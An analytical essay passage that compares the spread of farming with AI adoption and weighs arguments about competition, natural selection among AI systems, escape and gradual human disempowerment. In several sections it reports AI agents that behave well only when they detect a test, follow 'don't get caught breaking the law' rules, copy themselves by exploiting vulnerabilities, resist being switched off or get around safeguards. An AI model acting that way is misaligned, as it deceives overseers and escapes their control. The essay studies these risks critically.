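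It is even harder to establish whether adopters grow at their rivals' expense. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which AI tools raised an online retailer's sales. The researchers could not attribute all of the gain to a larger market, because some shoppers may have bought sooner or bought one thing instead of another. The experiments also did not account for how competitors would respond. The retailer is competing with other shops for a limited resource, as farmers did with foragers, only if its extra sales come at their expense.

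Even then, the slower firms may survive. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues modelled farmers and foragers with the kind of equations that economists have also applied to firms competing for a market. Under these equations, a few firms that keep people in charge will last if they win new customers faster than they lose customers to the delegating firms that fill the rest of the market. A private bank whose clients insist on a human adviser might manage this, but a discount broker probably would not.

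### Armed forces and states

An army grows if its government pays for more soldiers and weapons, or if its country conquers another and takes over its resources. Being effective does not by itself make an army grow, so selection among armies works mostly through the states that own them.

States fit the first condition well, because they keep different laws and institutions for generations. They also compete for territory, which is as limited as it was for the first farmers. But unlike a farming village that doubled in size, a state can double its output without taking its neighbours' land, so a slower neighbour can survive.

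Conquest could remove a neighbouring state, but it now very rarely does. Since 1945, most of the states that have vanished, such as Czechoslovakia and East Germany, have split up or merged. South Vietnam, which fell to the North in 1975, is one of the few exceptions. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored it within seven months. Even if conquest permanently removed one state every 20 years, three-quarters of today's roughly 200 states would still exist in a thousand years. At that rate, replacement would be far too slow to determine how governments use AI.

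The rate could change if AI-run forces had an advantage that reliably won wars. War can transfer resources all at once, so a single campaign might shift as much as a century of faster growth. The recent record comes from a period of nuclear deterrence and strong norms against conquest, and AI might weaken either. But states watch one another closely, and most would try to acquire the same advantage long before losing to it. Replacement would be the main process only if the advantage came too suddenly for others to copy.

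### AI systems in the farmers' place

So far, the farmers have stood for the groups that delegate. They could also stand for AI systems, with people as the foragers. This version of the comparison is more alarming, and in some respects it fits the conditions better.

A forager could learn to farm or marry a farmer, but a person can never become an AI system to keep up with one. AI systems pass on their abilities through copying, so they could multiply much faster than people. A copy takes minutes, while a human being takes nine months and, as Hendrycks puts it, around 20 years of schooling and parenting. People and AI systems could also come to need the same things, such as jobs, money, energy and land.

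Even so, the comparison fails in a basic way, because people build AI systems, decide how many there should be, and pay for their upkeep, while foragers did none of this for farmers. Losing a job to an AI system is also different from losing the means to raise children, and a society could let machines do most of its work without its population shrinking.

Humans and AI could also merge. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that the two could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once fused into the ancestor of all complex cells. The idea is speculative, but it is closer to what happened in the Dutch wetlands, where foragers and farmers became one population, than to what happened in Denmark.

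### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the fullest case that AI systems could displace people through natural selection. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

For the first claim, he uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which are stated without reference to genes or living things.

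- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many different AI agents, since armies, companies and private users want different things from them.
- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt old models and reuse designs and training data, which is enough, even without exact copying.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. People will copy agents that are cheaper or more accurate, but perhaps also agents that only seem useful or are hard to switch off.

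To see how the conditions work together, suppose that 10 of 100 AI systems are deeply embedded in their owners' business and so are hard to switch off. These leave an average of 1.5 successors each, and the others leave one. In the next round, 15 of 105 systems are hard to switch off, or about 14 percent. After ten rounds, more than 85 percent are, although nobody wanted this. Hendrycks adds that AI could go through millions of generations in a human lifetime.

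The conditions establish that selection happens, but not that it outweighs what developers intend. Hendrycks relies on competition to make that case. In his scenario, people check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake, to save time. Then they give the system vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose out to those that don't. This is the same argument as the one for compulsory delegation, but Hendrycks uses it as a step towards a further conclusion about what the AI systems will be like.

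He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that displaced it learn for themselves, and their makers often cannot explain or predict what they do. This is good evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems are selfish, because a system that nobody understands may still do what its users want.

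The second claim depends on Hendrycks's unusual definition of a selfish agent as one that spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. His main example compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will usually perform better, and companies will copy it.

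He then considers why selection might favour kindness to people instead, and rejects each reason. Animals help others that can help them in return, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to one another than to us. Cooperative groups can beat selfish ones, but a group of AI systems would do better without slow human members. These points are persuasive for AI systems that no longer need people. But while people still own the computers and pay the electricity bills, AI systems gain a lot by helping them.

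The definition also makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. Hendrycks counts it as selfish behavior when an AI system does a task so well that workers lose their jobs, but such a system could still obey every instruction its owner gives it.

### The breeder objection

The economist Tyler Cowen raised an early objection to Hendrycks's argument in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He argued that people will copy the AI systems that please them, and that few people try to hire ruthless assistants. AI would therefore evolve to please people, at least for a while. Cowen asked Hendrycks for a formal model that included these choices, since such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics.

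Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. In the example above, if developers instead made 1.5 successors for each docile system, docility would spread just as fast. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows that AI development involves natural selection only in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, but then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. They do not claim that bred systems must be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may breed AI systems to kill.

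Hendrycks anticipated this in an appendix, where he argues that people who seem to be choosing are often only passing on competitive pressure. A developer who selects against selfish traits may produce a weaker agent, and others will build the stronger one. Testing may not remove the traits either, because a capable agent can behave well when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Once a business depends on an agent, it may be too late to choose another.

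Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They also argue that deception can't explain where selfishness comes from, because an agent that hides its selfishness to survive testing must already be selfish. This is correct but less reassuring in practice, since a trait that arose by accident in training could persist for the reason Hendrycks gives.

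Much of this disagreement depends on who suffers the harm. Air passengers care about crashes because they are on the plane, and an AI system that cheats its owner will likewise lose customers. But if an AI system fixes prices or hides pollution without getting caught, its owner benefits and other people are harmed. Buyers would then select for the trait that Hendrycks fears, unless a regulator stops them. The breeder objection shows that AI systems need not become selfish towards their owners, but it doesn't show the same for everyone else.

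### Whether people can keep control of the copying

The debate resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. They accept that the difference matters but doubt that breeding will stay under control. Farmers breed cattle for milk or corn for size, traits that don't help either one escape, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species.

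In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on their paper, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This is a weak comparison, because a chess program can act only on the board and has no information about the people who run it. He has a stronger answer to another of their objections, that nobody is in charge of the breeding when thousands of users can copy and modify a freely available model. He points out that countless medieval farmers also improved their crops without any central plan. Many people with different aims can still breed a crop or a model, and they may be less likely to converge on one dangerous type.

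Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they will miss rare failures, and they can't select against a failure they haven't seen. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If customers give the system a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

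They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but the ability removes a technical obstacle to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines a measurable threshold between the two.

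Boudry and Friederich agree with their opponents that AI systems could become dominant and resist being switched off if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape. Attempts to destroy them would then favour the ones hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Even so, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

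The history of farming is a reason to doubt that last step. A parasite that kills every host dies with them, which limits the harm it does. Farmers did not live off foragers, so they lost little when the foragers disappeared. Escaped AI systems would resemble parasites as long as they needed people to run power stations and make computer chips. If machines could do that work too, the systems would compete with people as farmers competed with foragers, and they would no longer need to keep anyone alive.

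## What imitation would imply for AI adoption

In central Anatolia, foragers mostly took up farming themselves. If foragers everywhere had done the same, farming would be a closer precedent for a bank that delegates to AI because its rivals do. It still would not show that anyone lacked a choice, because people also copy their neighbours when nobody pressures them.

### Four reasons to imitate

| Reason | A forager family | A firm that might delegate to AI |
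|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | Stored barley feeds the family through the lean season | The AI system settles complaints better than staff did |
| Prestige | Farmers are rich, and serving bread impresses guests | The most admired firm in the industry has done it |
| Error about later costs | Nobody foresees the diseases of a crowded village | Nobody foresees that staff will forget how to do the work |
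| Fear of losing to rivals | Neighbours will take the land unless the family farms it | Rivals with lower costs will take the firm's customers |

If rivals could make a binding promise never to take land or customers from anyone, a family would still plant barley if it wanted food for the lean season, wanted to impress its guests, or had overlooked the risk of disease. A family that farmed only to avoid losing its land to rivals would stop. So adoption supports the claim that people were compelled only when they adopted out of fear of losing to rivals. A group that adopts a practice for its benefits might also have been unable to refuse it, but its adoption isn't evidence of this, because it never tried to refuse.

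These motives are hard to separate. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that communities often look up to richer or more powerful ones, so the neighbours people most admire may also be the ones they have most reason to fear. Error is also hard to identify, because many of farming's harms fell on later generations. A couple who began growing barley beside a good fishing river may have judged their own interests correctly and gained from the crop all their lives, while their great-grandchildren, in a crowded village, were worse off than foragers.

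### Adopting before the threat arrives

In Dafoe's theory, competition drives adoption, yet most groups adopt new technologies when nobody is attacking or bankrupting them. He explains this by arguing that people internalise competition. He calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test wing designs in a wind tunnel and eliminate the bad ones before anyone flies them. Similarly, a government can imagine a war it would lose and change its policies in time. Anticipatory adoption means adopting a practice because one expects to lose to rivals otherwise.

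Leaders sometimes state this motive openly. In 1931, ten years before Germany invaded, Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and would "go under" if it did not catch up in ten.

Most cases are less clear, but two kinds of evidence would help distinguish anticipatory adoption from free choice. If fear of rivals is the motive, groups sheltered from rivals should adopt more slowly than exposed ones. If the fear is justified, groups that adopt should gain at the expense of those that don't.

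| | Adopters gain at others' expense | Adopters don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Sheltered groups adopt more slowly** | Competition compels adoption | Groups act on a mistaken fear |
| **Sheltered groups adopt just as fast** | Groups adopt willingly, but those that refuse may suffer | Groups adopt for benefit or prestige, or in error |

The effect of shelter from enemies is hard to study because sheltered groups often get less information too. Tokugawa Japan was an island country that limited foreign contact, so it had both less to fear and less opportunity to learn. An ideal study would compare groups that know equally well what a technology can do but face different threats.

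A few farming cases come close to showing adoption without pressure. Foragers in Tunisia and on Gotland seem to have taken up parts of farming when they had few or no farmers nearby to fear. But neither group became full-time farmers, so these cases don't show that people would have freely chosen all of farming.

A mistaken fear can also come true because people act on it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if firms delegate to AI only because each expects the others to, they could create the pressure they feared once suppliers and customers come to expect the speed of AI. Jedlička also expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke opposition and conflict, so workers could strike in response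 to the same forecast that led their firm to delegate.

### States under more and less pressure

The best statistical evidence on sheltered and exposed groups comes from comparing countries. Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each technology, they calculated the yearly growth in units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so a country that sent fewer telegrams after it got telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

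They measured competition by how evenly states shared power. Each state has a share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *n* states have average shares π₁ to πₙ, then

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

This measure of concentration is 0 when all states have equal resources and 1 when a single state has them all. If one of four states has 70 percent of the resources and the others have 10 percent each, it is √[(0.52 − 0.25) / 0.75] = 0.6. Actual values ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad argue that low concentration means more competition, because a state is more likely to refuse to concede in a dispute with a rival of similar strength.

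When concentration fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, the expected growth in technology use rose from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. Over ten years, use would grow by about 72 percent instead of 52 percent. Concentration alone accounted for about 40 percent of the year-to-year variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. But even a model that also included wars, the type of government and the distance to other users accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation among individual countries and technologies.

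Televisions and cash machines are less useful in a conflict than lorries, railways or power stations, so fear of rivals should affect their adoption less. When Milner and Solstad left these two out, the relationship between competition and adoption became about 20 percent stronger. Anticipatory adoption predicts this, but televisions and cash machines are also recent inventions, so part of the difference could be due to the period in which they spread. States also responded more to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated.

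Some countries may adopt a technology slowly because they can't get it, rather than because they feel safe without it. Milner and Solstad suggest that a few dominant states can agree to keep technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

Sweden's first railways are a rare case where the threat changed while people's knowledge stayed much the same. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and several private attempts had failed. Opponents said, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon approved large public investments. Its members had long known that railways could move troops. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications.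 In the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

Fear clearly affected when Sweden built its railways, but they were also worth building because they cut freight rates by more than half and travel times by about nine-tenths. The government also had to overcome large landowners, who resisted railways for decades because they feared the political effects of industry. In Milner and Solstad's model, foreign threats weaken such resistance, because even people who lose from a new technology would suffer if their country lost a war. So a minister who says that a country "has no choice" but to adopt AI may also be arguing one side of a domestic dispute.

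The study provides good evidence on whether exposed groups adopt faster, but it does not test whether the states that adopted gained at others' expense. Sweden was not attacked, and nobody can know what would have happened to it without railways.

Similar tests are possible for firms. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that industries adopt new technologies faster when their largest firms have a smaller share of revenue. For AI, one could compare a water company that has a legal monopoly with electricity suppliers that compete for similar households. If the water company lets AI systems settle bills and complaints as early as the electricity suppliers do, fear of losing customers is probably not the reason. If only the electricity suppliers do so, the next step would be to check whether the first ones took customers from the others.

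### When a free first step is hard to reverse

People can adopt a practice freely and still be unable to give it up later. People could not give up farming once it had raised the population above what foraging could feed. In the earlier example of a valley that can feed 100 foragers or 2,000 farmers, suppose that all 100 foragers take up farming because they like it. If their numbers then grow by 1 percent a year, there will be about 122 of them after 20 years and almost 2,000 after three centuries. Foraging could still feed only 100, so returning to it would leave about 22 people without food after 20 years and about 95 percent of the valley without food after three centuries.

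A single family could still go back to foraging, but only if few others did the same. Farmers had also cleared woodland, and after several generations few of them would have known how to live from what remained. Going back was easier where there were few farmers and plenty of wild food, as was the case for the farming ancestors of Scandinavia's Pitted Ware people.

This forces people to keep farming, but it does not mean their ancestors were forced to start. Whether the current generation could stop is therefore a poor test of whether an earlier one chose freely.

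Delegation could have a similar effect. Suppose a bank has 50 loan officers who each decide 20 applications a week, or 1,000 in all. It hands these decisions to an AI system, lowers its fees and grows until it receives 20,000 applications a week. To return the decisions to people, the bank would have to hire 950 more officers or turn away 95 percent of its applicants. The bank is much better off than the valley, since it can train officers over several years and nobody starves if it shrinks. But if all banks had grown this way, there might be too few experienced officers to teach the new ones.

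*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts a similar process across the economy, in which firms need more AI to keep up once AI systems set the pace of business, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. It compares the result to a power grid, which a country cannot shut off without enormous harm. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because people depend completely on electricity but still decide what to use it for. Delegating decisions to AI is riskier because people would lose practice in making those decisions themselves.

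Dafoe thinks people who make such arguments often exaggerate how much an early choice determined the outcome, because the path a society took was usually the more practical one anyway. He accepts that technologies gain momentum, as when American cities spread out to suit cars and became hard to serve any other way. But a bank may keep its AI system either because it can't go back or just because the old way was worse.

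### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to society as a whole. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future in many small steps, as machines become more competitive than people in one role after another, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. This "gradual disempowerment" could happen even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

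The argument assumes that institutions serve people because they need them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff their offices, and firms need workers and customers. This gives people leverage, since they can strike, resign or shop elsewhere. If AI systems do the work and the firms that own them fund the state, a government can neglect its citizens with less harm to itself. Culture could also drift away from what is good for people if AI systems produced most of it.

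Each step in adopting AI can look reasonable to the people taking it. A ministry might let an AI system process benefit claims so that people get their money within a day instead of a month. It might later let the system revise the rules, because the system has the most information about the cases, and close the department that handles appeals. Nobody in the ministry wants citizens to lose their influence, but there may be no official left who could notice an unfair rule and change it.

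The change could begin before anyone formally delegates work to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. If these teams outperform people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will gradually move away from those values even while a person still approves every step. The paper adds that deferring to an AI system is not inherently a problem, just as a patient loses nothing by following good advice.

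Farming fits the general pattern of small, sensible steps with a bad long-run result, but it is a poor precedent in one respect. It made human labour more valuable to those in power, because kings needed people to work the fields, pay taxes and serve as conscripts. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which nobody needs people's labour, and the farming record has nothing comparable.

Jedlička's main objection is that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, so a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition is implausible. This is a strong objection to gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But Milner and Solstad's results suggest that opposition may weaken when it matters most, since foreign rivalry helps governments override people who resist a new technology.

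*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises two other objections. The first is that people could respond to the problems as they emerge. This is plausible for harms that people notice early, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, but less so for harms they notice only after losing the leverage to respond. The second is that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. Whether it would be good depends on which people the AI serves. An AI that faithfully obeys a company's owners may still make the company's workers unnecessary, so people could lose influence even if every system does what its owner asks.

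Losing relative power is also not always a disaster. Aristocrats lost much of their influence during industrialisation, and most of their descendants live better than they did. People might live well in an economy run by AI if they owned shares in it or the state taxed it on their behalf. But the aristocrats' descendants could still work and vote, whereas people who live entirely on dividends or state payments depend on others to keep paying them.

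### How AI is spreading now

OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it has 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of them probably find AI useful or are curious about it, though a student may also worry about falling behind classmates. Few can be using it because they fear bankruptcy or conquest. The user count shows how fast people will take up AI when a first try costs almost nothing, but not how many decisions they hand over to it.

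Firms have moved more slowly. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 20 percent of European Union firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The survey covers what firms use AI for and why some have decided against it, so it provides little evidence of whether adopters feared their rivals. One of its categories also combines software that automates workflows with software that assists in decisions, so that category doesn't separate delegation from assistance.

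Usage records come closer to measuring how much work people delegate to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that when businesses used its AI model, Claude, through their own software, 77 percent of that use was automation, meaning the customer handed over a task with little further discussion. For people who used Claude through its chat app, the figure was about half. These figures are more than a year old and describe one company's customers. They also probably overstate delegation, because an employee may have Claude write a whole report and still check it before anyone acts on it.

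In the four-country survey described earlier, executives expected effects from AI that most of them had not yet seen. Firms that adopt AI before the gains appear may be afraid of their rivals, but they may also be hoping for the gains. A more useful survey would ask executives whether they would still let AI systems make decisions if no competitor could do the same.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. They give the example of medicine, where clinical trials still take years even if AI finds promising drugs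 quickly. They want researchers to ask how to make trials faster.

If they are right, rivals are a less urgent threat than they seem, because they will also be slow to benefit from AI. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Firms would then have most reason to delegate decisions whose results they can check, such as which parts to reorder, and less reason to delegate the choice of what to make.

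The disagreement with *Superintelligence Strategy* is largely about whether competition can remove the bottlenecks. The paper predicts that firms will replace human managers because keeping them would be an immediate economic disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage would vary greatly between industries. If developing a drug takes ten years, and the company spends four months of that waiting for its managers to decide things, letting AI make every decision instantly would save about 3 percent of the time. In an online advertising auction, where a sale takes a fraction of a second, a firm that insisted on a person's approval could not take part. Fear of rivals may therefore be a poor reason for a drug company to delegate decisions to AI, even if it is well founded in advertising.

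## Whether groups can refuse and survive

The argument that groups will have to delegate to AI assumes that those who refuse can neither protect themselves from their rivals nor agree with them to hold back. The spread of farming is mixed evidence for this. Foragers in the Dutch wetlands went without full farming for about 2,500 years, while those in Denmark soon disappeared. Today's firms and states also have ways of refusing that no forager had.

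### Japan behind the sea

Dafoe's main example of shelter is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1867. He told 80,000 Hours that Japan had firearms and then "uninvented" them. The shogunate gathered all of Japan's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. For roughly 200 years the samurai stayed at the top of society and Japan wanted little to do with the outside world.

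In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived to open Japan to trade. His steamships moved against the wind without sails, and he demonstrated the damage their cannon could do to the shore. He told the Japanese he would return in a year with more ships to finish the negotiations. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

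Wiblin pointed out that Japan had this freedom because it was surrounded by sea, and that a people on the Asian steppes would have feared invasion far more. Dafoe thought Japan's choice lasted only until Western powers decided to force a different one.

Japanese historians have rejected the part about guns as contrary to the archives, according to Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the story famous abroad with a 1979 book. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The "sword hunt" of 1588 was mostly about who could carry swords, which were a mark of rank.

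*Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes tight government restrictions on making and owning guns, but adds that gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate. So neither the guns nor the skill to make them disappeared.

Perry's ships still outclassed anything Japan had, so the case shows that a foreign threat can force a country to adopt new technology. The case is much weaker evidence that a society can renounce a useful technology for two centuries. Japan's long civil wars had ended and no foreign power was attacking, so its rulers had little reason to improve their weapons. Dafoe's theory predicts slow adoption under those conditions, whether or not anyone had decided to refuse the technology.

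The case also shows that a group can survive when its refusal ends. The shogunate fell, but Japan kept its independence, and within a century it was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia. It could catch up because Western countries sold it ships and taught its students. A country that fell behind in AI could recover in the same way only if those ahead were still willing to sell to it.

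### What could shelter a group from AI

Laws can protect human decision-making within a country. Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a licensed health professional, rather than an AI system, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. Like the trading halts on stock markets, these rules bind local competitors equally.

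This works best where the law can reach everyone who might provide the service. A hospital has to treat patients where they are, but someone in Illinois can still discuss their troubles with a general chatbot. A car-parts maker that keeps people in charge may have to compete with foreign factories run by AI. A tariff could protect its sales at home by making customers pay more, but it wouldn't protect its exports.

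Shelter can also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. Suppose a country that protects human decision-making grows by 2 percent a year, and a rival of the same size grows by 5 percent. The rival's economy will be twice as large after about 24 years and ten times as large after about 80. If the rival grows by 10 percent a year, its economy will be ten times as large after about 30 years. The sheltered country gets richer too, but it can afford a shrinking fraction of its rival's defence spending, and its citizens may start to want what people in the rival country have.

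Nuclear weapons could protect a state that can't match its rival's economy or AI-run forces, if enough of them would survive an attack to make attacking it foolish. That protection would weaken if AI helped the rival find missile submarines or disable the systems that command the weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many others rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Deterrence also doesn't help businesses, such as banks, that are losing customers.

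### Keeping people in charge of key decisions

A group may not need to refuse AI, because it can use AI for most of its work and have people make the most important decisions, much as the wetland communities farmed a little and went on fishing. Whether this arrangement is stable depends on how much the people slow the work, what they cost and how many mistakes they catch.

Suppose developing a product takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent working and 10 waiting for managers to make decisions. Removing the managers would save 10 percent of the time. Now suppose AI does the work ten times as fast. The work takes 9 days and the decisions still take 10, so removing the managers would save more than half the time, even though they are no slower than before.

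This is the best reason to expect partial adoption to break down as AI improves, but the firm can respond by having managers make fewer decisions. If they decide only whether to sell the product, and that takes them two days, removing them would save two days out of 11. The pressure to remove managers also stays low where AI can't speed up the work itself, as in clinical trials.

The financial cost of human review depends on how many decisions people check. Suppose an AI system settles an insurance claim for 10 cents, and a reviewer who earns $40 an hour spends six minutes checking it, which costs $4. Reviewing every claim would make the process 41 times as expensive. Reviewing only the 5 percent with the most at stake would raise the average cost per claim to 30 cents. Even the full $4 is only 0.2 percent of a $2,000 claim, so an insurer could probably afford it unless its margins were very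 thin.

Review can also pay for itself. If the system made a $1 million mistake once in every 100,000 claims, these mistakes would cost an average of $10 a claim. A $4 review would cover its cost if it caught at least 40 percent of them. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, described another kind of risk, reporting that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. If such behaviour is costly enough, firms that keep people in charge could outcompete firms that don't, and the premise that delegation brings an advantage would be false for those decisions.

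Human review doesn't help if reviewers approve whatever the system suggests. In 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency whose computer-generated credit scores lenders use. It held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. Regulators can look for the same problem in a bank's records, such as an officer who approves 600 loans an hour and so spends six seconds on each.

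AI companies are themselves partial adopters. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model (The Straits Times (2026), *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*). That figure doesn't cover decisions about what to build or release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants people to keep meaningful supervision over AI that builds new AI. Otherwise, he argues, its abilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to them (Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Because AI companies have such close rivals, few companies face stronger pressure to drop this supervision. How much of it they keep over the next few years will therefore be good evidence on whether partial adoption can last.

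Microsoft has drafted rules under which it would accept some loss of performance in its own AI models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models would have to allow shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. At the time, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Its commitment to the rules will be tested if customers start leaving for models that finish more tasks because they have fewer limits.

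A group that hands some decisions to AI must also be able to take them back. Dafoe recommends asking, before any large spending on new infrastructure, whether the investment will make it harder to change course later. A bank, for example, could have its loan officers decide a share of applications themselves every week so that they stay in practice.

### Agreeing to hold back

The largest difference between foragers and modern states is that states can make agreements with their rivals. Farming took about 2,700 years, or more than 100 generations, to spread from the Aegean to Denmark. Denmark's foragers could hardly have known what had happened to the foragers of the Balkans, and no institution spanned the continent. An agreement among foragers would also have been useless unless the farmers had joined it, because the farmers were taking the land.

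Governments can discuss what AI might do before they have delegated much to it. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody checks whether either country complies, but both have good reason to comply, since a nuclear war started by a software error would be a disaster for both. Agreement is harder when delegating decisions to AI would give one side an advantage.

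Tokugawa Japan is a better example of agreed restraint than of refusal. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would use guns against the other. During protests over taxes, villagers fired guns as signals but not at people. Lords held back partly because they would have lost their legitimacy by shooting villagers. Villages also enforced their own rules, and one refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because it judged him selfish. But a powerful government backed this restraint. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used weapons in a dispute over land or water, and there is no world government that could threaten states in that way.

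Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of societies delaying, restraining or abandoning a technology, though he says many need further analysis. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because unbuilt technologies leave few traces and people later assume they would never have worked.

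Some of these cases are better evidence about compulsion than others. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the United States could already destroy any city, so it gave up little by not building it. The abandoned nuclear programmes are better evidence, because nuclear weapons work and some of the states had nuclear-armed rivals. Even in those cases, outside protection or assurances often made restraint easier. South Korea dropped its programme in the 1970s under American pressure, but it also had American protection. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it.

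Maas's list also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, an account that Japanese historians reject. Other cases may prove weaker than claimed when specialists examine them.

In *No True Scotland*, a later essay, Maas argues that premodern societies should count as evidence about how much choice people have over technology. He accepts that competition can matter a great deal, but warns of survivorship bias, because some stateless peoples prospered beside empires or outlasted them but left fewer traces, having built less in stone. If he is right, more groups refused and survived than the record shows. The record can also make refusal look more successful than it was, because forager groups that lasted longer left more skeletons than those that soon disappeared, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

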